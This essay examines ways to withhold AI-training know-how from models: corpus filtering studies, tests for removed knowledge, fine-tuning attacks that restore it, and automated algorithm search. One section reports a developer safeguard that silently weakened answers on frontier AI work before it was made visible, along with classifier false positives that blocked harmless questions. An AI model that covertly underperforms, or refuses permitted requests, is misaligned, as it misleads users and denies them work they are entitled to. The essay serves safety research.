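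Builders of a domain-restricted system therefore need a rule for internal records as well as public documents. Internal records are easier to handle in one respect, because the company knows where it keeps them and can leave out a whole archive. But agents also post code and comments in public repositories, so a web corpus collected in 2027 will probably contain more of this material than one collected in 2023. Builders also can't treat all logs from scientific work as safe, since an agent that trains a network for a chemistry project may record the same lessons about failed runs. If the restricted system itself runs training experiments, its logs will contain whatever it rediscovers, and builders who train its successor on those logs will reintroduce that know-how.

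## Filtering know-how out of a training corpus

Training know-how makes up a tiny part of a corpus with trillions of tokens, so builders need software to find it. Corpus filtering removes chosen documents or passages before training begins. Developers already filter for other purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing near-duplicates, explicit content and sensitive personal data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI has filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and quotes a researcher's complaint that companies reveal very little about how they filter. The published experiments mostly concern biology and medicine, so anyone filtering out training know-how has to adapt the methods used there.

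### From a written rule to a retrained model

Builders start by writing an inclusion rule, which defines the text to remove. For training know-how, it might cover any passage that reports what worked or failed when people trained large neural networks, unless the result follows from shared mathematics or an allowed field needs it. People applying the rule will want examples near the boundary. Under this rule, the corpus keeps Adam's update formula and Young's checkpoint rule but loses the changes that rescued OPT-175B and DeepSeek's list of the parts of a network that tolerate 8-bit arithmetic. Builders also have to define "large" in the rule and specify whether it covers configuration files, tables and logs.

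People then label sample documents according to the rule. If one document in a thousand contains know-how, a random sample of 10,000 will include only about ten examples, so labellers have to look in likely places, such as technical reports and issue threads. They also need plenty of near misses, such as a statistics textbook or a chemistry paper that uses a neural network, so that the filter can learn to distinguish them from know-how.

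Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) show what can go wrong at this stage in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They wanted to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's pretraining data but had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. They tested several classifiers on these documents using F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the harmful documents and raises few false alarms. A large model that followed written instructions scored 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

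The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on the small one. Filtering with both checks did not reduce the trained model's knowledge of weapons, and its score rose slightly. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Builders should therefore measure a filter's accuracy on real documents.

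The next step is to combine a keyword list with a classifier, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). A language model drew up the list from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program searched the corpus for the listed terms and passed about 91% of documents without further review. Any document with at least two of the terms could go on to the classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Because the keyword search cleared most of the corpus, filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

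The classifier scores each document, and builders remove those above a chosen threshold. They then train two models from scratch on the same number of tokens, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus for comparison. In one version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced removed documents with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. In a filter for training know-how, the replacements could be texts on statistics and numerical optimization.

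The same filter has to cover midtraining, post-training and any synthetic text. Otherwise, an unrestricted model that writes practice problems for the new one could reintroduce the knowledge the filter removed. Finally, builders test both models for that knowledge and for damage to other abilities.

### Why a good filter still makes many mistakes

Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens and 0.1% of them, or 10 billion, are training know-how. A keyword search flags 99% of the know-how and 8% of everything else. A classifier then removes 96% of the flagged know-how and 25% of the flagged harmless text. Together, the two stages remove 95% of the know-how (0.99 × 0.96) and wrongly remove 2% of the rest (0.08 × 0.25). These figures are invented, though O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged about 8% of documents.

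This filter leaves 0.5 billion tokens of know-how in the corpus and discards about 200 billion harmless ones. It throws away 21 harmless tokens for every token of know-how it removes, because harmless text is a thousand times more common. Moving the threshold reduces one error at the expense of the other. At the low threshold in this table, the classifier removes everything that the keyword search flagged:

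| Threshold | Know-how caught | Harmless text removed | Know-how left | Harmless text discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 2 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 0.5 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens |
| Low | 99% | 8% | 0.1 billion tokens | 800 billion tokens |

With the middle threshold, about one in 20,000 of the remaining tokens is know-how, but training may repeat those tokens. Ai2 repeated its highest-rated web text up to seven times, and a clear explanation of how to train a model would probably get a high rating. Seven repetitions would turn 0.5 billion tokens of know-how into 3.5 billion.

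The 200 billion harmless tokens lost are only 2% of the corpus, but most would come from subjects that resemble machine learning. If half of them came from a scientific collection of one trillion tokens, the system would lose a tenth of its scientific training data.

Builders also cannot be sure of the 95%. If they test the filter on 300 known examples and it catches 285, the true rate could plausibly be from 92% to 97%, which would leave between 0.3 and 0.8 billion tokens in the corpus. The true rate could be even lower, because the examples labellers find are probably the easiest to recognize.

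### Evidence from hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter removed every document that the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the shorter final stage. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

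The researchers tested what the models still knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

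The models also remained resistant to learning the hazardous subject after O'Brien and colleagues trained them on it for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within several hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text undid one such safeguard but did not restore the biology missing from the filtered models.

That attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining and took around 17 hours on two chips, so a determined opponent could easily do more. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part would be finding good text to train on. The biology documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce. Good text about training models is easier to find, because many of the relevant reports, logbooks and playbooks are free to download.

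Filtering did not stop the models from using information in their prompts. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when they could read the abstracts. A post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of the subject did prevent this, but no combination of defenses held up when the models were trained further and then given the abstracts with the questions. A system without training know-how could presumably also use a technical report pasted into its prompt.

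O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the subject to the training data. This didn't work any better than filtering alone, and further training on such documents often increased the filtered models' scores. Planting bad advice about learning rates would probably cause similar problems.

Chen and colleagues had a more modest result. They settled on using only the small classifier, and filtering with it at their chosen threshold lowered the model's score on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose, and code did not decline significantly. Mathematics performance didn't either at that threshold, but the results were noisier and got worse at some other thresholds, which matters for a system built to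 do mathematics.

### Removing passages instead of documents

Removing a whole document discards too much when only a few of its paragraphs need to go, as with the DeepSeek-V4 report. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

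The experiments tested two filtering methods. The first keeps the flagged tokens in the model's input but leaves its predictions of them out of the loss, so the model gets no direct training in producing them. The second also replaces the flagged tokens in the input with a placeholder, so the model is never exposed to them.

On medical text, the largest model trained with the second method did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The largest model used only about 900 times the compute of the smallest, so the 7,000 figure appears to be partly extrapolated. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology and none in other sciences. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

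This measure of ignorance is very close to a compute-equivalent gain, so builders could also apply it to training know-how. But it measures how well a model predicts text about a subject, and a model that predicts technical reports badly may still be good at choosing a learning rate. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about their classifier, which finds tokens related to medicine rather than those that most improve medical skill.

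Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens using the internal features of an existing language model, each with a short description such as "references to health and medical information". If a token strongly activated at least two medical features, they labelled it medical, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one. They used these labels to train a small classifier that took little enough compute to run on the whole corpus. Its F1 score was 0.894 on web text. When they flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors weakened the filter considerably.

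One proposed remedy for a poor classifier is to lower its threshold for flagging text, so that it removes much more. A large enough model can still learn the permitted subjects from what remains, though it performs somewhat worse on everything. This could suit a developer with text to spare, but the corpus for a domain-restricted AI is already smaller than an ordinary one.

Missing labels are another problem for filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, proposed an alternative called GRAM, which confines each sensitive subject to its own removable group of neurons. In a test described in their forum post, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, half of the training data had no labels. Filtering let the unlabelled text through as ordinary data and removed much less of the sensitive knowledge than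 GRAM did. One of the subjects was a niche programming language, so these methods also apply to code. But a niche language has a distinctive syntax, whereas code for training a large model looks much like other scientific code.

### Why machine learning may be harder to filter than biology

No published study appears to have filtered out machine-learning text and then measured how much machine learning the model still knew. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Alignment Pretraining*, which tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly. They removed most discussion of AI from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, roughly as Beren had proposed. In test scenarios, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one.

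The keyword list used to filter the pretraining data flagged 9.30% of it. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were the most common triggers, and many of the flagged documents were about science or software. A single use of the word "transformer" was enough to flag a document, so the list would presumably have caught articles about electrical equipment too. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven general benchmarks, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model. None of the seven benchmarks tests whether a model can train another model, and none would show whether the filtered model had become worse at using neural networks in physics.

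Training know-how is hard to filter by keyword, partly because terms such as "gradient", "temperature", "attention", "expert" and "batch" have ordinary meanings in other fields. The name of a dangerous virus, by contrast, rarely appears in an unrelated document. A list of longer phrases, such as "loss spike" or "tokens per parameter", would flag fewer unrelated documents but miss text that expresses the same idea in other words.

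Know-how is also spread across many kinds of text. An appendix to an astronomy paper may describe a way to keep a network from diverging. In a code repository, the same advice may be one line of a configuration file that sets the warmup to 2,000 steps, with no explanatory text for a classifier to detect. A filter that removes such files also removes working scientific software.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. If so, it should work well on the remedies for DeepSeek's loss spikes, which few documents describe, and much worse on the widely repeated ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio is a poor candidate for withholding anyway, so a narrow inclusion rule that leaves it out avoids some of the hardest filtering.

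Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* raises the possibility that some capabilities are so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Diagnosing a failed training run may be one such capability, since much of it is ordinary reasoning about feedback, noise and numerical error.

A filter that removes machine learning text could also remove text that helps a model behave well. In the forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a reader considers removing all mention of reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the test. The model would probably reward hack less often at first. But if training later rewarded some cases by accident, a model that did not understand the problem would be more likely to become misaligned and less likely to correct itself. Reports on reinforcement learning often discuss reward hacking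 alongside the training recipe, so an inclusion rule should probably keep that discussion and remove only the recipe.

### Testing that the know-how is gone

A low score on a quiz doesn't show that a system would be bad at training models. A more convincing test would have three parts, and the builders would run each one on both the filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model.

**Factual questions** test knowledge of specific findings, such as which layers need higher precision in 4-bit training, or what happened when Meta's engineers replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent. The builders should discard any question that a model can answer from the options alone. They should also include questions on shared mathematics, such as the largest stable learning rate for a given curvature. If the filter works, the filtered model would score close to chance on the findings and about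 as well as its unfiltered twin on the mathematics.

**Settings for an unseen run.** Evaluators give each model a description of a network, a dataset and a compute budget, and ask it to choose the optimizer, learning rate, warmup, batch size and weight decay. The combination should be unusual enough that no published recipe fits. The evaluators then train the network with each model's settings. If the twin's settings reach a target loss in 5,000 steps and the filtered model's need 8,000, the missing know-how raises the compute needed by a factor of 1.6. Settings picked at random from a reasonable range provide a baseline. A hundred runs of a 130-million-parameter network would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, which most developers can afford. To test knowledge that matters only at large sizes, evaluators could ask the model to predict which settings worked in documented large runs that finished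 after the corpus was collected.

To test whether a model can diagnose a broken training run, evaluators sabotage some small runs, for instance by cutting the warmup, repeating a block of data or routing most of the tokens to one expert. They give the model the loss curve and other measurements, then score its explanation and the next experiment it proposes. Some of the runs should be healthy, with a harmless bump in the loss, because the model should also recognize when a run needs no fix.

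The filtered model will probably not score zero on the second and third parts. A good physicist who had never trained a network would also get some of those problems right, so evaluators should give them to a few such people. If the filtered model does about as well as they do, its remaining ability probably comes from shared mathematics. If it does much better, the filter has probably missed something.

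Evaluators should then repeat the tests with technical reports in the prompt, and again after training the filtered model on the removed text. The number of tokens it needs to match its twin indicates how durable the effect of filtering is. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since a stronger attack may exist.

Tests for damage should focus on the permitted subjects closest to the filtered material. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. For training know-how, the closest subjects are statistics, numerical optimization, parallel computing and the use of small neural networks in science. A suitable task would be to train a small network to approximate a computationally intensive simulation, since a chemistry or physics system might have to do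 this.

### Looking it up or working it out again

Critics of filtering argue that a capable model can get around it by searching for the missing text or working out its content from what it still knows. Its builders would need another safeguard to prevent this, and the critics argue that a safeguard good enough to do so would make the filter unnecessary.

Larger models may also need less text to learn from. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that small amounts of mislabelled text may matter more as models learn from fewer examples. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering could become less effective again in very large models, which might pick up a subject from the few samples that slip through. So far, though, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has widened with size, up to 1.8 billion parameters in their experiments and up to 5 billion in those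 of Roland and colleagues. Both sizes are far below those of today's leading models, so it is still unclear whether the trend continues at that scale.

The usual reply is that filtering makes the other safeguards more effective. According to the forum post on GRAM, a model trained without virology would have to read a great deal about it before it could help anyone build a weapon, which takes extra compute and gives the developer a chance to notice. Rathi and Radford add that a model working through an unfamiliar subject has to do much of its reasoning in writing, where a monitor can read it, while a model that learned the answer in training reveals much less.

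The reply is reasonably strong for weapons because the developer wants to catch the user, but it is weaker for self-improvement because the user may be the developer. A company that wants faster AI research has no reason to stop its own system from reading DeepSeek's reports, and reading a report takes far less compute than repeating the experiments behind it. The filter therefore needs matching restrictions on the system's search tools and on the documents staff may give it.

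## Limiting answers instead of knowledge

A developer can also leave training know-how in a model and limit how much the model helps people use it. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, so it contains whatever Mythos 5 learned about training models. The two models differ in their safeguards. Most of Fable 5's safeguards cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), but one covers the development of frontier language models, the most capable ones of their time.

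### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic left this safeguard out of the list in its launch announcement and disclosed it in Section 1.5 of the system card, a 319-page report on the model's safety. According to the original wording, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building pretraining pipelines or distributed training infrastructure, or designing accelerators, the chips that train and run models.

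When one of the other safeguards flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. For frontier development, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well and without any notice. Anthropic named three ways to do this:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text of a request before the model processes it.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers that software adds to the model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction.
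- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour and leaves the rest alone.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. This could be a large share of those organizations' requests. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. They probably use Claude more than most, which would lower the share.

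Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's reasons. The company worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but a written ban is least likely to stop people who are willing to break it. Anthropic also mentioned that recent models could accelerate their own development.

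### The reversal

AI researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic gave way the next day. It told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and promised to send flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8. The revised card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), is dated 11 June. In the chat apps, flagged requests switch to Opus automatically and users are told which model answered. Developers whose software calls Claude directly get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have a weaker model answer instead. The revised card keeps the three examples but omits the traffic estimate and the remark about models accelerating their own development.

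In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard, it said, can be narrower, produces very few false positives and is ready sooner. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company warned users they might see more false positives with the visible safeguard while it refined the classifiers.

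In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi accepts this explanation but argues that hiding the safeguard was still a serious mistake. If a hidden safeguard affects 0.03% of requests but makes people suspicious about 3% of them, it does more harm than a visible switch that affects 0.3%. That seems right, because an engineer who gets a poor answer about a loss curve can't tell whether the question was hard or the answer was weakened, and so has reason to doubt good answers too.

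The hidden version also resembled one of the risks Anthropic assesses in the card, which is that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. Anthropic's own safeguard would have made Claude less useful for some of that research without telling the researchers. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, called a model that gets less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI".

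### Objections to the restriction itself

On launch day, Lambert asked why Anthropic didn't downgrade such requests openly, and the next day the company announced that it would. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Frontier development has no clear border with safety research. The researchers who tested filtering hazardous biology out of a corpus had to train several models from scratch, so they needed a pretraining pipeline. A request for help with that pipeline can look the same as one from a rival company. Model size would distinguish the two, since models with 6.9 billion parameters are far from the frontier, but a question about loading data efficiently may not mention it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a related worry, that the limits would stop academics from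 benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part. Anthropic responded that the classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

The classifiers made mistakes, though. One user reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, which is work that a restriction on training know-how would try to keep available. The biology safeguard was even less precise. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model. Anthropic wrote in the revised card that it had put robustness and coverage first so it could launch sooner, and that it would work on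 precision afterwards.

Anthropic seems to have made progress on false positives. As of September 2026, it lists frontier development on a help page among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. But most of the requests the classifier flags could still be harmless, as with a corpus filter, because so few requests concern frontier development.

Critics also suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. Lambert thought the safeguard had far more to do with protecting the company's competitive position than with safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. A reader of Zvi's review guessed at another motive. If Anthropic trained Fable on its internal documents, the model might reveal trade secrets that had taken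 a lot of research and compute to work out. This is the kind of know-how a company would most want to keep from its rivals.

Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that bans on using a model to build competing systems are standard across the industry. It also cited national security, saying that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that Claude shouldn't help adversaries catch up by optimizing their chips.

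These reasons don't all apply to the same people. An American company with excellent safeguards is a competitor under the terms of service, but it isn't a reckless developer or a foreign adversary. A chip designer in a hostile country may be a security concern without training any models. Each reason depends on who is asking, but the classifiers detect what the request is about. The safeguard therefore does poorly on the test of principle, because its stated reasons would lead to different decisions about new cases. A commercial motive would explain its coverage at least as well as the safety argument, although that doesn't show which mattered more to Anthropic.

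Zvi thinks the motive was probably a mixture and sees nothing wrong with a company refusing to help build its competitors' products. In the same review, Zvi makes the best case for the whole policy. Anthropic was never going to release Mythos 5 to everyone, so the realistic alternative to Fable 5 was Opus 4.8 for every request. More than 95% of early Fable sessions triggered no fallback, and users who did trigger one got the model they would have had without Fable 5. According to Zvi, Ball came to a similar view after the reversal and regarded the remaining safeguards as crude but basically necessary.

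That argument shows that most users gained from the release. It doesn't address the concern about concentration of power, which is about how far Anthropic moves ahead of everyone else. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while limiting others. In a post that Willison quotes, Howard proposed the reverse: the laboratory with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier work, and everyone else should have access. The frontier would then stand still by definition. (Howard doesn't actually want to slow self-improvement, and was arguing that a company that does should restrict itself.)

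Howard's rule would stop working as soon as another laboratory caught up, unless the new leader accepted it too. Anthropic had raised this problem in an essay on self-improvement a few days before the launch. It wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development. But according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers could then catch up.

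This is a reasonable answer to Howard's proposal, but it leaves the imbalance in place. OpenAI and Google can use their own models for AI research, while universities, nonprofits and small companies mostly can't, so the safeguard probably hinders them more than it hinders Anthropic's main rivals.

### What applies now

The safeguard remains in place, though Anthropic says less about it. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, mentions only biology and cybersecurity. But a much later footnote shows that Anthropic tested the model with blocks related to AI research, and that Opus 5 answered the blocked requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* includes frontier development in the billing rules for Opus 5 and 5.5, so the safeguard is no longer limited to the Fable models. Anthropic charges customers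 for requests that these classifiers block before any output, a policy it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

It is less clear what applies to Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, and gives separate figures only for cybersecurity and biology. The introduction to the previous card also left out the limit on frontier development, so its omission here doesn't mean that Anthropic has dropped it.

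The industry standard that Anthropic refers to is a ban in the terms of service, which does not technically prevent users from breaking it. Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's filters as a whole were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

### Sorting requests and sorting knowledge

Anthropic's safeguard sorts requests by their apparent purpose and scale, while withholding training know-how sorts facts by whether they follow from shared mathematics or are needed in an allowed field. The table shows how each would probably handle the same request.

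| Request | With Anthropic's safeguard | With training know-how withheld |
|---|---|---|
| A student asks why a high learning rate ruins training | Fable answers | The system answers |
| A company wants a communication plan for training on 100,000 chips | A weaker model answers | The system answers, because this is mostly general computing |
| A company wants help designing an accelerator | A weaker model answers | The system answers if chip design is an allowed field |
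| A historian asks which changes rescued OPT-175B | Fable answers | The system doesn't know |
| The developer's own engineer wants a reinforcement learning recipe | An unrestricted internal model answers | The system doesn't know |

A restriction on knowledge would leave the model with most of its knowledge of distributed training and accelerator design, two of Anthropic's three examples. Limiting answers can cover both subjects because it lets the model keep the general computing knowledge it needs for other work. Anthropic's examples don't include post-training recipes, which are among the best candidates for withholding, but the list isn't meant to be complete.

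Leaving the knowledge in the model makes mistakes much easier to correct. Anthropic replaced its hidden safeguard within days without retraining Fable 5. If builders filter a corpus badly, they may have to repeat the whole pretraining run. A developer can also give trusted users more access, as Anthropic does through its verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, whereas a model trained on a filtered corpus lacks the knowledge no matter who uses it.

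The disadvantage is that the restriction exists only where the developer applies it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 doesn't have Fable 5's classifiers. Anyone who stole the weights would also get the know-how.

Even for the public, the safeguard withholds only the help that the new model could give beyond what its substitute can. The first substitute, Opus 4.8, is a general-purpose model and presumably knows a good deal about training networks, so a blocked user still gets the help that the best public Claude could give the day before the launch. By September the substitute was Opus 5. If Anthropic keeps updating the substitute, outside developers will get better help over time, though still not from its best public model.

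The safeguard does not slow self-improvement at Anthropic, because its own researchers can use unrestricted models. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic judged that the model was well below its human engineers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. Zvi noted a tension between that judgment and the safeguard, since Anthropic considered the same model useful enough to rivals to restrict. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which makes the safeguard's failure to cover Anthropic's own research more important.

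Anthropic's November model comes closer to a restriction on the system itself, because the company held back two of the model's AI research abilities during training. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share that model, so vetted partners get the same limits as the public. But Zvi notes that METR's estimate was for a newer model that Anthropic uses internally. To slow its own progress, a developer would have to apply the limits to the models its researchers use, and it would need a way to stop itself from lifting them when a competitor pulled ahead.

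## Testing whether search can rediscover the know-how

A developer that withheld training know-how from its own research models would still need to know how soon those models could rediscover it. The estimates so far, such as 120 tiny models to find a data mixture, count the runs needed once someone knows which search to do. A system without the know-how would also have to work out what to try.

### Search as a loop

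In automated search, a program repeatedly proposes a change to a training method, trains a small model with it, scores the result, and keeps the change if the score is the best so far. The compute required is the number of trials multiplied by the compute per trial.

Suppose a trial takes one chip 20 minutes. If one random change in 10,000 helps, the program needs about 139 days of chip time per improvement. A better-informed program whose proposals help one time in 20 needs less than seven hours. Know-how speeds up the search mainly by raising the share of proposals worth testing.

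### Evolution from empty programs

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used this loop at Google to search for whole learning algorithms. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up the memory, made predictions, and learned from each example. The programs could use 65 operations of roughly high-school level, such as multiplying a vector by a number, but no derivatives. The search started with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it picked a few programs at random (usually ten), copied the best of them with a random change, and deleted the oldest program in the population.

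Good programs were so rare that pure guessing found an acceptable one only once in 10 million tries, even for fitting a straight line. Evolution was five times as efficient on that task, and its advantage grew as tasks got harder.

When Real and colleagues gave the search data labelled by small neural networks, and only the operations such networks need, it rediscovered a two-layer network and the code to train it by gradient descent. With the fuller set of operations, its best program correctly distinguished between two types of object in tiny photographs 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network that people had designed and tuned with the same total compute. That program normalized its gradients and summed its weights over time, which resembles the weight averaging that engineers use.

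In another test, the team started from the evolved network and allowed only ten passes over 800 examples. A falling learning rate appeared in all 30 searches, compared with 3 of 30 searches that allowed 100 passes. So at least one standard training practice can emerge from trial and error alone.

A typical run of the main search took five days on 10,000 processor cores, or about 137 years of work for one core. Each trial was also so small that a core could get through thousands of programs per second, whereas nobody can train even a small language model that fast.

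People had also supplied the search with the three-part structure, the training loop, the memory for vectors and matrices, and the score. The programs processed one example at a time, so the search could not have found a technique that works on batches. Afterwards, the team had to study the winning code by hand to learn which numbers acted as hyperparameters.

### From AdamW to Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, narrowed the search to the optimizer and started it from AdamW. Each program received the weights, the gradient and the current learning rate, so the search didn't have to find a way to compute gradients or set a schedule. Programs could combine 45 mathematical functions. Even in this easier search space, the best of more than 2 million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

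Evolution did better, producing some programs that resembled published optimizers and one that became Lion. Lion blends the current gradient with a running average of past ones and keeps only the sign of the result, so every parameter moves by the same amount, apart from weight decay. Earlier optimizers, including one from 1993, also used signs, but Lion updates its running average differently. The raw program contained an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that did nothing useful, and people removed them.

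The searches took about 3,000 days of chip time on Google's TPU v2. That chip can do at most about 4.5 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the total was no more than 1.2 × 10²² operations, or about 1% of a training run of 10²⁴ operations. A company could afford that, but a single TPU v2 would need about eight years to do it.

*OPTScientist* (2026) describes a trade-off in designing these searches. If the search space allows any code, many programs are invalid, but a narrow space yields only variants of known methods. The designers of both Google searches knew machine learning well and could judge how broad to make the space. A restricted system would have to choose its own search space using general mathematics.

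### Language models as proposers

A language model can propose changes that make sense, which greatly reduces the number of trials a search needs. Most public tests use the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, usually on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The Muon optimizer came out of this contest.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. The agent starts with the training script of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. If the next record cut the time from 10 minutes to 8, an agent that gets to 9.5 has recovered 25% of the speed-up. Each run allowed 20 attempts and took about ten hours on eight chips.

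Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% when it had pseudocode for the missing change, and 46% at best when it also had written descriptions. The gap between the results with and without hints gives a rough idea of how much written know-how helps an agent, although the models of early 2025 often failed to use it. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third, even with every hint.

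The human contestants had relied heavily on published work. METR classified 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Ideas imported directly from papers and software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by a factor of 1.6. A system that had never read those papers would have to invent much of what the contestants imported.

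Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four started from the record at the time, and METR rated none of them a deep idea, though it says much the same is true of recent human records. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Nobody has disclosed how much compute these agents used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed them.

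More capable agents with larger budgets have since caught up with the human contestants on one track. Contestants on this track can change only the optimizer and related settings, and are scored by the number of training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents initially aimed to beat 3,500 steps. After about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, the best agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

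Both agents could read the other contestants' submissions, and the winning recipe used a variant of Muon that another contestant had published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work, but sometimes to restart an agent or steer it away from an overused method.

The company then cut off internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models, each using eight H200 chips for up to about nine days. The agents started with only a tuned Muon script that needed 3,290 steps and the knowledge that something better existed. The human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap. Its longest run used about 1,700 GPU-hours. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and most models closed less than 30%.

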